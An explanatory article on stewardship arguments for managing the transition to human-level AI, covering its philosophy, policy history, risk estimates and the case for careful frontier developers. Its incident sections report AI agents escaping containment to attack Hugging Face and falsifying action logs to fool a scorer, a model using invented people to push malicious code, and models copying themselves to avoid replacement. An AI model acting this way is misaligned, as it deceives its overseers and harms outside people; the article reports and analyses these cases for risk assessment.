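# Stewardship Arguments for Managing the Transition to Human-Level AI

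## What stewardship of the transition to human-level AI means

Stewardship arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) hold that people who can influence how human-level AI arrives should manage its arrival on behalf of everyone else, and be accountable to them for how they do it. The arguments start from a belief, shared by many researchers and company leaders, that the technology could bring very large benefits or a permanent catastrophe, and that human decisions will help determine which. Some proponents conclude that careful companies should build the technology, others that governments should take charge of it, and others that nobody should build the most capable systems until someone can show that they are safe. Some critics think a small group of stewards is the wrong answer, and would prefer faster development or a society better able to absorb shocks.

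### Basic terms

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as capable people. Definitions vary, and OpenAI's February 2023 plan, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, uses a slightly higher standard, defining AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field.

AI already does some work at the level of leading experts. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpoge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The problem had been open since 1859. The same autumn, AI systems found critical security flaws in core internet infrastructure, according to Dean Ball's lecture *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI published as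 Ball's own view.

The transition is the period in which human-level AI and its successors are built and put to use. Frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models of their time, influence it most directly. Much of their safety work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and society intend. Those aims can differ, so a system that does what its owners intend may still harm everyone else.

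An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. One route that people in the field often discuss is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. The Free Press Journal reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of that process if nothing constrains it. Proposals to slow AI development call for either pacing or a halt, which is the stronger measure. Pacing means slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. A halt is a ban on building more capable AI for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met.

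### The history of the word

The word "steward" comes from the Old English *stig*, a hall or household, and *weard*, a keeper. A steward ran a house or an estate for its owner, and sometimes governed a territory for a monarch. Similarly, a trustee in law controls property for the sole benefit of other people and must give them regular accounts. Stewards and trustees are both appointed by someone with the authority to do so. No one has that authority for human-level AI, and the companies that call themselves stewards appointed themselves, which is one reason the word is contentious in this context.

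Hans Jonas is a modern philosophical source for the idea that living people hold something in trust for people not yet born. In his lecture *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that all earlier ethics had assumed that human actions had only nearby, short-term effects. Its rules governed how people treated those living around them, and it assumed that nature needed no human care. Jonas thought modern technology broke these assumptions because its effects accumulate, spread across the planet and cannot be undone. He reasoned that such power creates an equally large responsibility, which covers whatever the power can destroy. He asked whether the living world had become "a human trust", and remarked that no previous ethics had prepared people for "such a role of stewardship".

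Jonas used the word "stewardship" for the care of nature and "responsibility" for the duty to future people. He expressed this duty as a new imperative to act so that the effects of one's actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He addressed the imperative more to public policy than to private conduct, because only collective action operates on the scale that threatens this permanence. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* develops the same ethics at length, on metaphysical and explicitly secular grounds.

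Two points in Jonas's 1972 lecture matter for the AI debate. He observed that our ability to predict a technology's effects lags behind our ability to build it, and he considered this ignorance a reason for restraint. He also admitted that a person can choose to sacrifice the future for the present good without contradicting themselves. Logic alone therefore cannot establish the duty his imperative imposes, and he thought only metaphysics could.

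The phrase entered AI policy by a different route, through the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in May 2019. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers revised in May 2024, contains five "principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI": inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The legal scholar Backer (2019) linked the wording to an idea of responsible stewardship already popular in business writing on sustainability. Forty-two countries signed up at the start, including all 36 OECD members at the time, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).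 The OECD now counts 47 adherents, including the European Union. Adherents make a political commitment that is not legally binding.

The Recommendation's list of definitions does not include stewardship. OECD's *Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being (Principle 1.1)*, a commentary on the opening principle, comes closest to defining it. It describes responsible stewardship as a recognition that "AI actors and stakeholders can, and should," encourage the development and use of AI for beneficial outcomes, with appropriate safeguards, throughout a system's life. AI actors play an active part in that life, for example by designing or operating the system. Stakeholders are everyone involved with or affected by AI systems. This definition makes nearly everyone a steward, including the people stewardship is meant to benefit. That breadth suits a standard meant for hospitals, employers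 and ministries alike, but it blurs the line between those who hold power and those who depend on how others use it.

For the OECD, stewardship is care for AI systems that people build, buy and run. The revised Recommendation provides, for instance, that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that behaves badly. This remedy works only if somebody is still in a position to apply it. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD commentary on the 2024 revision, describes the principles as addressing tangible risks such as cyberattacks and privacy breaches "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the organisation studies separately. OpenAI used the idea more narrowly in 2023, when it wrote that it wanted to "carefully steward AGI into existence" by releasing successively stronger systems so that society could adjust.

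OpenAI's sentence is about stewarding the arrival of a technology, which the company proposed to create on behalf of humanity and whose risks it had decided to treat as existential. An existential mistake might leave nobody able to repair it. An estate steward takes over an estate that already exists, whereas an AI developer creates the danger along with the benefit. It makes more sense to say that the developer holds humanity's future in trust, since its work may improve or end that future. The steward's job then includes deciding whether to build at all. In 2023 OpenAI thought it neither possible nor desirable for society to stop AGI forever. In its late 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, the company wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control by building it. The two positions are consistent because the first concerns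 AGI and the second superintelligence, but the second makes refusing to build an explicit option.

Much of the safety literature makes the same argument in terms of responsibility. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AGI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. Everyone knew whose job it was to get that launch right. No institution yet has the equivalent job for AGI, so the responsibility "has to fall much more broadly, for the time being". This is a stewardship argument that makes the appointment problem explicit. When there is no proper steward, the duty passes to whoever is in a position to act.

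### The three claims inside the argument

Stewardship arguments all include three claims: that human choices can influence the outcome of the transition, that those who can influence it have a duty to do so, and that they must answer to the people whose lives it changes. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and much of the disagreement about AI policy comes from people doing so.

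Plenty of people in the industry talk as if the claim about influence were false. In November 2026, Wang called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only thing left to work on. He thinks that how humanity acts over the next year will have great consequences. Ball's lecture gives a reason to doubt that people have this influence. If a company's AI systems do nearly everything better than its staff, human managers only slow it down. Competition then pushes its owners and all their rivals to hand decisions over to AI, until people have lost control of the economy without anyone having chosen that result. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*, reported a similar helplessness among AI developers, some of whom want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop alone.

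These observations count against the power of any single company, but much less against the power of companies and governments acting together, since a shared rule can remove the competitive pressure that defeats each of them separately. So the influence claim has a modest form, about what everyone could do jointly, and an ambitious form, about what one well-meaning developer can do alone. The modest form is easier to defend, but a company that justifies its own building programme needs the ambitious one, so it is worth checking which form each argument relies on.

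The claim about duty is that those who can manage the transition must do so. Jonas based this duty on power, arguing that people are responsible for what they are able to destroy. A survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives some idea of where AI specialists place that duty. The researchers asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. They divided responsibility into capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm happen). Experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, meaning governments, regulators and standards organisations.

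The survey shows what specialists believe, not that they are right. Separating "can" from "should" is still useful, because ability does not settle what the duty requires. A laboratory that can build superintelligence might have a duty to the world to attempt it carefully, or to hold back. Ability also does not confer a right to decide. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) treat the practical power to govern digital systems and the legitimacy of governing them as separate requirements, and warn that ability without legitimacy is "authoritarian efficiency".

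That warning leads to the claim about answerability, which separates stewardship from rule by well-meaning experts. Saeri and colleagues found that the people most exposed to AI's harms, its users and the general public, are not the people whom experts consider most responsible for preventing them. Those who decide therefore bear only part of the harm from bad decisions, and good intentions offer little protection against that incentive. Frontier developers acknowledge the problem in writing. Anthropic lists a seizure of power by a group of people, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the worst catastrophes it can foresee. Its tests of legitimate power include whether elections, courts, a free press or institutional oversight can check that power. OpenAI wrote in late 2026 that society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but neither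 this statement nor Anthropic's gives the public a way to overrule a company.

It is also unclear who belongs to the group the steward answers to. People who hold a person-affecting view judge a choice only by its effects on those who already exist, while people who hold an impersonal view consider all the lives it leads to, including those of people not yet born. A patient waiting for a cure can complain about delay, but future generations cannot complain about recklessness. As Jonas put it, "the non-existent has no lobby". Future generations also cannot instruct or dismiss anyone who claims to act for them.

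The main positions in the debate differ in what they do with these claims.

- Developers who want to build carefully at the frontier accept all three, and add that taking part is what gives them influence, both over policy and industry norms, as in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), and through a "race to the top", the claim that one developer's good safety practice pushes rivals to copy it.
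- Those who look to governments also accept all three but deny that a company can satisfy the demand for answerability by itself, and Engin and colleagues go so far as to call putting the public interest first a responsibility that only the state is placed to discharge.
- Opponents of building superintelligence accept the duty and the answerability but deny that anyone can yet steer such a system once it exists, so that for Mowshowitz the only plan that avoids handing over control, and is not at least as doomed, is to leave it unbuilt.
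- Advocates of faster development reject the influence claim where it concerns central managers, whom they do not trust to foresee enough to steer well, and they regard delay as a harm for which somebody should answer too.
- Those who would strengthen society instead accept that people can influence the outcome, but deny that it depends mainly on the few who build the technology, and so they place much of the duty on the institutions that will have to live with it.

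## Why the same technology is thought to promise so much and threaten so much

Hopes and fears about human-level AI both start from what it would be able to do. A system that can design a medicine has most of the knowledge needed to design a poison, and one that can run a research laboratory could also run a secret police force. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote about the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Both essays define "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks on anything a person could do at a computer, runs at 10 to 100 times human speed, and exists in millions of copies. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

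*How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that economic growth has always depended on people because only they could do flexible work and turn new ideas into products. If AI could do that work, its owners could copy it as fast as they could obtain computers, and the copies could design better AI as well as better drugs. Even allowing for bottlenecks, some researchers think a century of progress could fit into a decade. Qureshi expects such AI to bring both great prosperity and serious dangers. New weapons could appear faster than defences against them, and people would share the economy with an AI workforce that might not need them.

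If AI's benefits and dangers come from the same capabilities, a reason to expect the benefits is usually a reason to take the dangers seriously. An investor who expects AI to cure most diseases cannot dismiss the dangers by saying that computers will never be that clever. Doubters have to be consistent too. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) considered general intelligence remote, and so argued that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. That position was consistent, but events have since overtaken one of the main reasons for it. The commentary saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Within a year, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was writing that AI produced much of the company's code and was already speeding up work on its next models.

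### Where benefit and danger come apart

Capability alone makes an AI system neither beneficial nor catastrophic. To bring benefits, the system must also do roughly what its users want, and hospitals, firms and governments must put it to use. To cause a catastrophe, it usually has to pursue harmful aims of its own or be controlled by someone with harmful aims.

A person who expects AI to be very capable and easy to align can therefore expect most of the benefit and less of the danger. But easy alignment removes only one of the five dangers Amodei lists, that AI systems turn out to have hostile aims. He introduces another, terrorists using AI, by assuming that the systems follow instructions. The other three are a dictator or company using AI to seize power, mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth, and the upheaval that very fast change could bring. Obedient systems could even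 make it easier to seize power, since they would not refuse unlawful orders.

Someone who expects strong capability but slow adoption can be calmer about both the promise and the threat, at least for a while. Cures will reach patients later if hospitals take ten years to change their routines. A hostile AI system would also have less to seize while people still hold the important jobs in the economy. Qureshi agrees that AI systems could overpower humanity more easily if people had already given them crucial roles.

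However, slow adoption does little about dangers that arise on a developer's own computers. The two most closely studied incidents of 2026 both happened during testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, investigated one of them and warned in its *Incident Report* (2026) that harm may come from agents exceeding their authority in internal research, as well as from people misusing public models. So slow adoption may delay the benefits more than it delays some of the dangers.

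### The promise, measured and projected

Amodei's best-known forecast about the benefits, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, is that AI could give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. The essay also describes large gains in neuroscience, economic development, peace, and work and meaning. The medical forecast concerns a future system and assumes that a shortage of excellent researchers is the main constraint on biology. It also assumes that AI can shorten the slow physical steps, such as growing cells and following patients through a trial, or run many of them at once.

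The measured benefits are smaller and better established. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Because the trial assigned women at random, it is strong evidence that the software helps radiologists find cancer, but it does not yet show that more women survive. The software is also a specialised tool for reading images and is far from human-level AI.

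Mathematics gives better evidence about general AI systems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counts 32 of mathematicians' 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Not everyone in the field has welcomed the change. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an October *Le Monde* headline containing the complaint "They have annihilated my field of research".

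The mathematical results show what AI can do where thinking is the main bottleneck, since a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. In medicine, even a brilliant idea for a drug has to be tested in the human body, which takes time. The Swedish trial shows a benefit to screening that did not depend on the software generating brilliant ideas. Neither the mathematical results nor the trial tests Amodei's medical forecast, which needs general AI to shorten the whole path from an idea to a treatment that doctors can prescribe. The mathematical results do make it more plausible than it seemed in 2024 that AI could shorten the first half of that path.

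### The argument from capability and motivation

The best-known argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe combines a claim about what future systems could do with one about what they would try to do.

1. Developers will build AI systems that are much better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking and engineering.
2. They will give these systems goals and let them act alone for long periods, because that makes them useful.
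3. Developers cannot reliably give a system exactly the goals they intend.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and access, and harder to reach if someone switches the system off. A capable system will therefore tend to seek resources and resist interference, even if nobody asked it to.
5. People who try to stop such a system will face an opponent more capable than they are, and may permanently lose control of their future or be killed.

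This argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, stated the central idea in TIME's *New Tests Reveal AI's Capacity for Deception* (2024): "Any sufficiently intelligent system will carry out actions that further its objectives." Brookings illustrates the third step with a racing game. Developers wanted an AI agent to win but rewarded it for points, so it learned to drive in circles collecting points without finishing. For the fourth step, Brookings retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligence told to make paper clips. It takes over the world's resources to make more of them and fights the people who try to stop it, because they threaten production.

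Amodei accepts the first two steps but rejects two opposite views of the rest. The first is that AI systems will do nothing dangerous unless someone asks, just as a robot vacuum cleaner never plots against its owner. He disagrees because developers have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating in their models. He says training a model is more like growing something than building it. The second view is that training on many different tasks must eventually teach a system to seek power, since power helps with all of them. Amodei considers this a vague argument that its proponents mistake for proof. It assumes a system that pursues only one goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb many humanlike characters from the text they learn from. Later training favours some of these characters over others.

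He finds a more moderate argument harder to dismiss. Models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, and some of these behaviours will be persistent, coherent and destructive. For example, a very capable model might come to imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or take a moral idea to a murderous extreme. The overall risk can be real even if no particular scenario is likely. Tests might miss the problem because models can behave differently in different circumstances.

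If power-seeking follows from intelligence itself, as in the stronger version of the argument, bad behaviour should grow with capability whatever the developer does, but if it depends on how training goes, as in Amodei's version, it should vary from model to model. In one AISI analysis of cybersecurity tests, every model tried to cheat some of the time, but more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI concluded that training methods shape the behaviour substantially. This favours Amodei's version for the models tested. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because Amodei also notes that models become more coherent over long tasks as they improve, and the stronger version describes a coherent system.

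### Two incidents in July 2026

Until recently, evidence about the motives of AI systems came mostly from artificial scenarios. In late 2024, the safety organisation Apollo Research told models to pursue a goal at all costs and let them discover that a fictional company planned to replace them. According to TIME, the models tried to copy themselves to another server in 0.3% to 10% of runs, depending on the model. Apollo did not claim that the scenarios were realistic. In July 2026, AI agents acted against real companies and people.

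The larger incident began when OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It had reduced their safeguards and intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the main motive was to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the answers, but they wrongly inferred that the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. Some risked failing their own task to help the group. Others noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their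 task, but took part anyway. The agents had also developed a method for falsifying the record of an agent's actions to fool the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of it.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It partly blamed the test, which included 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during the training of the main model involved, and that training had reinforced it. The agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

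The behaviour resembles the fourth step of the argument on a small scale, because agents with a narrow goal sought credentials and access to achieve it. But the goal was to pass a test. The outside researchers did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, or how the behaviour arose in training. They had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

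Cotra gave a much more alarming personal reading in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expects that agents will soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and use it to corrupt the company's monitoring and its later models. She also wrote that the July agents were not trying very hard to hide or to plan far ahead, so her halfway estimate depends on a prediction that future agents will do both.

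The other incident took place at AISI, which ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a restricted-access model, accounted for 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards. Some tasks contained errors that made them look impossible, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. At first, AISI could not tell to what extent the model had believed it was in a simulation.

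AISI and Anthropic later replayed the episode. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when AISI told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 often agreed that an attack would cause harm and then carried on. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays the model began the attack 83% of the time, against 0% to 13% for three other models. These replays began from a chosen point in a run that was already going wrong, so the 83% figure does not show how likely Mythos 5 is to attack someone in ordinary work. The gap between the models still suggests that such behaviour is not inevitable at this level of capability. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*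 (AISI, 2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less but also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they recognised the test.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the summer's incidents as one phenomenon. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again—this time with a heap of deception*, he points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while AISI had itself provided the way out. He thinks the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the tests, which is a human failing that can be fixed. The incidents still disprove the claim that AI systems never do anything dangerous unless asked, but they do not show that any model has lasting hostile aims or that such conduct is common outside tests.

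### Misuse and concentrated power

The remaining routes to catastrophe don't require an AI that resists human control. Killing very large numbers of people has so far required rare skills, and few people with those skills want to do it. An AI system that supplied the skills to anyone who asked would remove that protection. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, AISI's feasibility scores for AI-written laboratory protocols, including ones that involve dangerous pathogens, rose sharply between 2024 and 2026. Bacteriology protocols went from below AISI's threshold of five to nearly nine on a ten-point scale. To make a weapon, someone with a workable protocol would still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

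AI could concentrate power by making rulers less dependent on other people's labour. Every ruler has needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate, but a government or company with a large enough AI workforce would need far fewer of them. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave five risks, including the concentration of power, more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if society took practical precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single very destructive hurricane can pass the financial threshold, so these answers are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

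### What experts estimate

The research group AI Impacts ran the newest large survey that covers extinction, collecting answers in December 2024 and publishing them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results for 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About half put the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the figures from the 2023 round.

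Several prominent people gave estimates of the risk in 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports the estimate that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave after a colleague resigned over the danger. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he also considers current models low-risk. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes a similar figure from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Klainerman records higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

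| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date given | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | The same | No date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasters in a tournament on existential risk (Saeri and colleagues) | Extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
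| Hinton (International Business Times) | AI kills all humans | A decade | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Hubinger (CBS News) | AI kills all humans | A decade | More than 10% |
| Irving (Klainerman) | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
| Williams (Klainerman) | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, gave no number but told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models more for high scores than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to find out about a scorer fit that description well. Christiano's statement is not directly comparable with Hubinger's,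 because a takeover might not kill everyone.

All of these numbers are judgments, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. They depend heavily on who answers. Only one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and those at frontier companies were probably underrepresented. Organisers asked the audience almost the same question before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, and the average answer was 50.5%. The wording of the question matters too. The AI Impacts respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the equivalent date for automating every occupation at 2098. These answers seem incompatible, and the respondents' estimates of extinction risk may be just as inconsistent.

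The surveys show that concern about catastrophe extends well beyond a few campaigners. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The surveys cannot establish whether the true risk is closer to 3% or 50%.

### Delay and irreversibility

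Many people who accept both the promise and the threat still think the threat should weigh more, because it could do irreversible harm. People who delay a technology that would have been safe lose its benefits during the delay but can usually have them afterwards, whereas nobody gets another attempt if an unsafe one kills everyone. A dictatorship that AI made impossible to overthrow would be almost as final. Jonas's view that ignorance is a reason for restraint draws on the same concern about irreversible harm.

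The argument for delay works only if the delay makes the transition safer. A society that waits ten years and then takes the same risk has gained ten years of ordinary life, but no safety. The delay must also end, or the benefits are lost as permanently as they would be in a catastrophe. And while people wait, they remain exposed to pandemics and other dangers that better AI might have helped prevent.

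Amodei also objects that if any action is justified when humanity's fate is at stake, even weak evidence could justify extreme measures, and he expects this to cause a political backlash. He prefers modest rules now, and stronger ones if clearer evidence of danger appears. But in her essay, Cotra doubts that another warning as clear as the July agents' misconduct will come in time, because future agents may hide their misconduct better and companies could play it down. Waiting for evidence is a sound policy for most technologies because people can correct their mistakes, but with human-level AI the decisive evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

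The most serious objection to delaying AI is that it would harm people who are alive now. About 60 million people die every year. Humanity may still receive a delayed benefit, but for someone who dies of cancer the year before AI finds a cure, the loss is as irreversible as extinction would be.

This reply shows that irreversibility alone cannot settle the matter, because delay and extinction both bring permanent losses. The remaining asymmetry is one of scale. Extinction would kill the patients who are waiting for a cure along with everyone else, and would also prevent every later life. The harm from delay therefore matters most on a person-affecting view, and the lost future matters most on an impersonal one. How much risk the benefits could justify then depends on how large the gains and losses are.

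The reply also relies more on projected benefits than on measured ones. A delay would cause deaths only to the extent that more capable AI would soon have prevented them, which depends on Amodei's medical forecast being roughly right. Radiologists caught the Swedish women's cancers earlier with specialised AI tools, and a pause in building human-level AI would not have to take such tools away.

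## The case for careful developers at the frontier

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all trying to build human-level AI, though they warn that it could do great harm. They defend building it by arguing that the world is safer with careful developers at the frontier than without them. The full argument has five premises.

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not any one careful company takes part.
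2. How developers build it makes a large difference to the risk.
3. The best safety research needs the most capable models.
4. Releasing gradually stronger models gives society time to adapt.
5. A leading developer can improve its rivals' conduct and help shape the law.

If these claims are true, a careful company that withdraws gives up its influence over something it cannot prevent. The argument depends mostly on the claim that someone will build powerful AI anyway. Without it, the other claims would show at most that careful building is better than careless building, and a critic could answer that not building is better still.

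The three companies don't all argue this way. Anthropic relies on the claim most openly. In its constitution for Claude, it calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused companies should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others. In its 2023 plan, OpenAI put more weight on the benefits, which it thought so great that a permanent stop would be undesirable as well as impossible. That would be a reason to build AGI even without careless rivals.

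Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, explain Google DeepMind's approach without arguing that others would build AGI anyway. They begin with benefits such as faster diagnosis and drug discovery, and accept that developers must prevent even a small possibility of harm from such a powerful technology. Most of their statement concerns safeguards. Google DeepMind wants to restrict access to dangerous capabilities, use AI to help people judge other systems' answers, and run monitors that reject or flag suspicious actions. It also wants international coordination. The statement doesn't give readers who doubt these safeguards a reason to go ahead without better ones.

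### Whether someone else would build it

Amodei made the strongest form of the claim in January 2026, when he wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, others will nearly as fast. He added that if every company in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he had earlier compared AI progress to a bus that people can steer but cannot stop.

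There is good evidence that one company's withdrawal would not end the race. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that only three to five companies, all American, could build frontier models until the Chinese company DeepSeek matched their engineering. He also estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250 million next year and about $60 million the year after, so more organisations could afford to build one.

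However, DeepSeek was following companies that had already shown what worked. Its success shows that rivals can catch up with a leader, but not that they would have moved as fast without one. Some of the people who now describe progress as unstoppable did a good deal to speed it up. Anthropic's founders were among the leaders. According to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of them developed the scaling laws, which describe how AI improves predictably with more computation and data, and their team then led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3.

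OpenAI's claim that society cannot stop AGI forever is easy to accept, but society might still be able to stop it for ten years. To justify building its next model, a company needs to believe that rivals would build something similar about as soon and with less care. That belief weakens the appeal to AI's benefits, because if rivals would deliver the same cures nearly as soon, the careful company can take credit only for the difference its care makes.

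The belief is also convenient for anyone who wants to build. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei deplored, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A financial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people without one, though it doesn't make a belief false. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, says in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he deceived himself in a similar way, playing down the risks for years because he loved the work.

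Believing that an AI race is inevitable can help make it so. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, on an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening. If people at every company continue because they expect the others to, the race goes on even if most of them would prefer to stop.

Amodei's view of what is possible has changed. In January 2026 he called even a substantial slowdown untenable and saw room only for a slight moderation, which democracies could make possible by denying chips to autocracies. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. If companies can choose the pace, they share responsibility for how soon powerful AI arrives, even if someone would build it eventually.

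Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. The answer would show whether Amodei builds AI mainly because he can't stop others from doing so, or because he thinks humanity should have it soon.

### How much care can change

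In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on what developers do, and is not fixed like a roll of "grim cosmic dice." Whether a terrorist can use a model to build a weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

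The incidents of July 2026 partly support him, since Mythos 5 attacked much more readily than other models in Anthropic's replays. But Mythos 5 was Anthropic's own model, and a company can be sincere about safety and still produce the worst-behaved model in a comparison.

How much a careful developer can achieve also depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Anthropic's 2023 document describes three possibilities. If alignment is easy, existing methods are nearly sufficient, and a less careful developer would probably avoid catastrophe too. If it is hard but solvable, a serious scientific effort could decide the outcome, and a careful developer could do the most good in this case. If it is practically impossible, no one should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic says its job would be to gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent its development.

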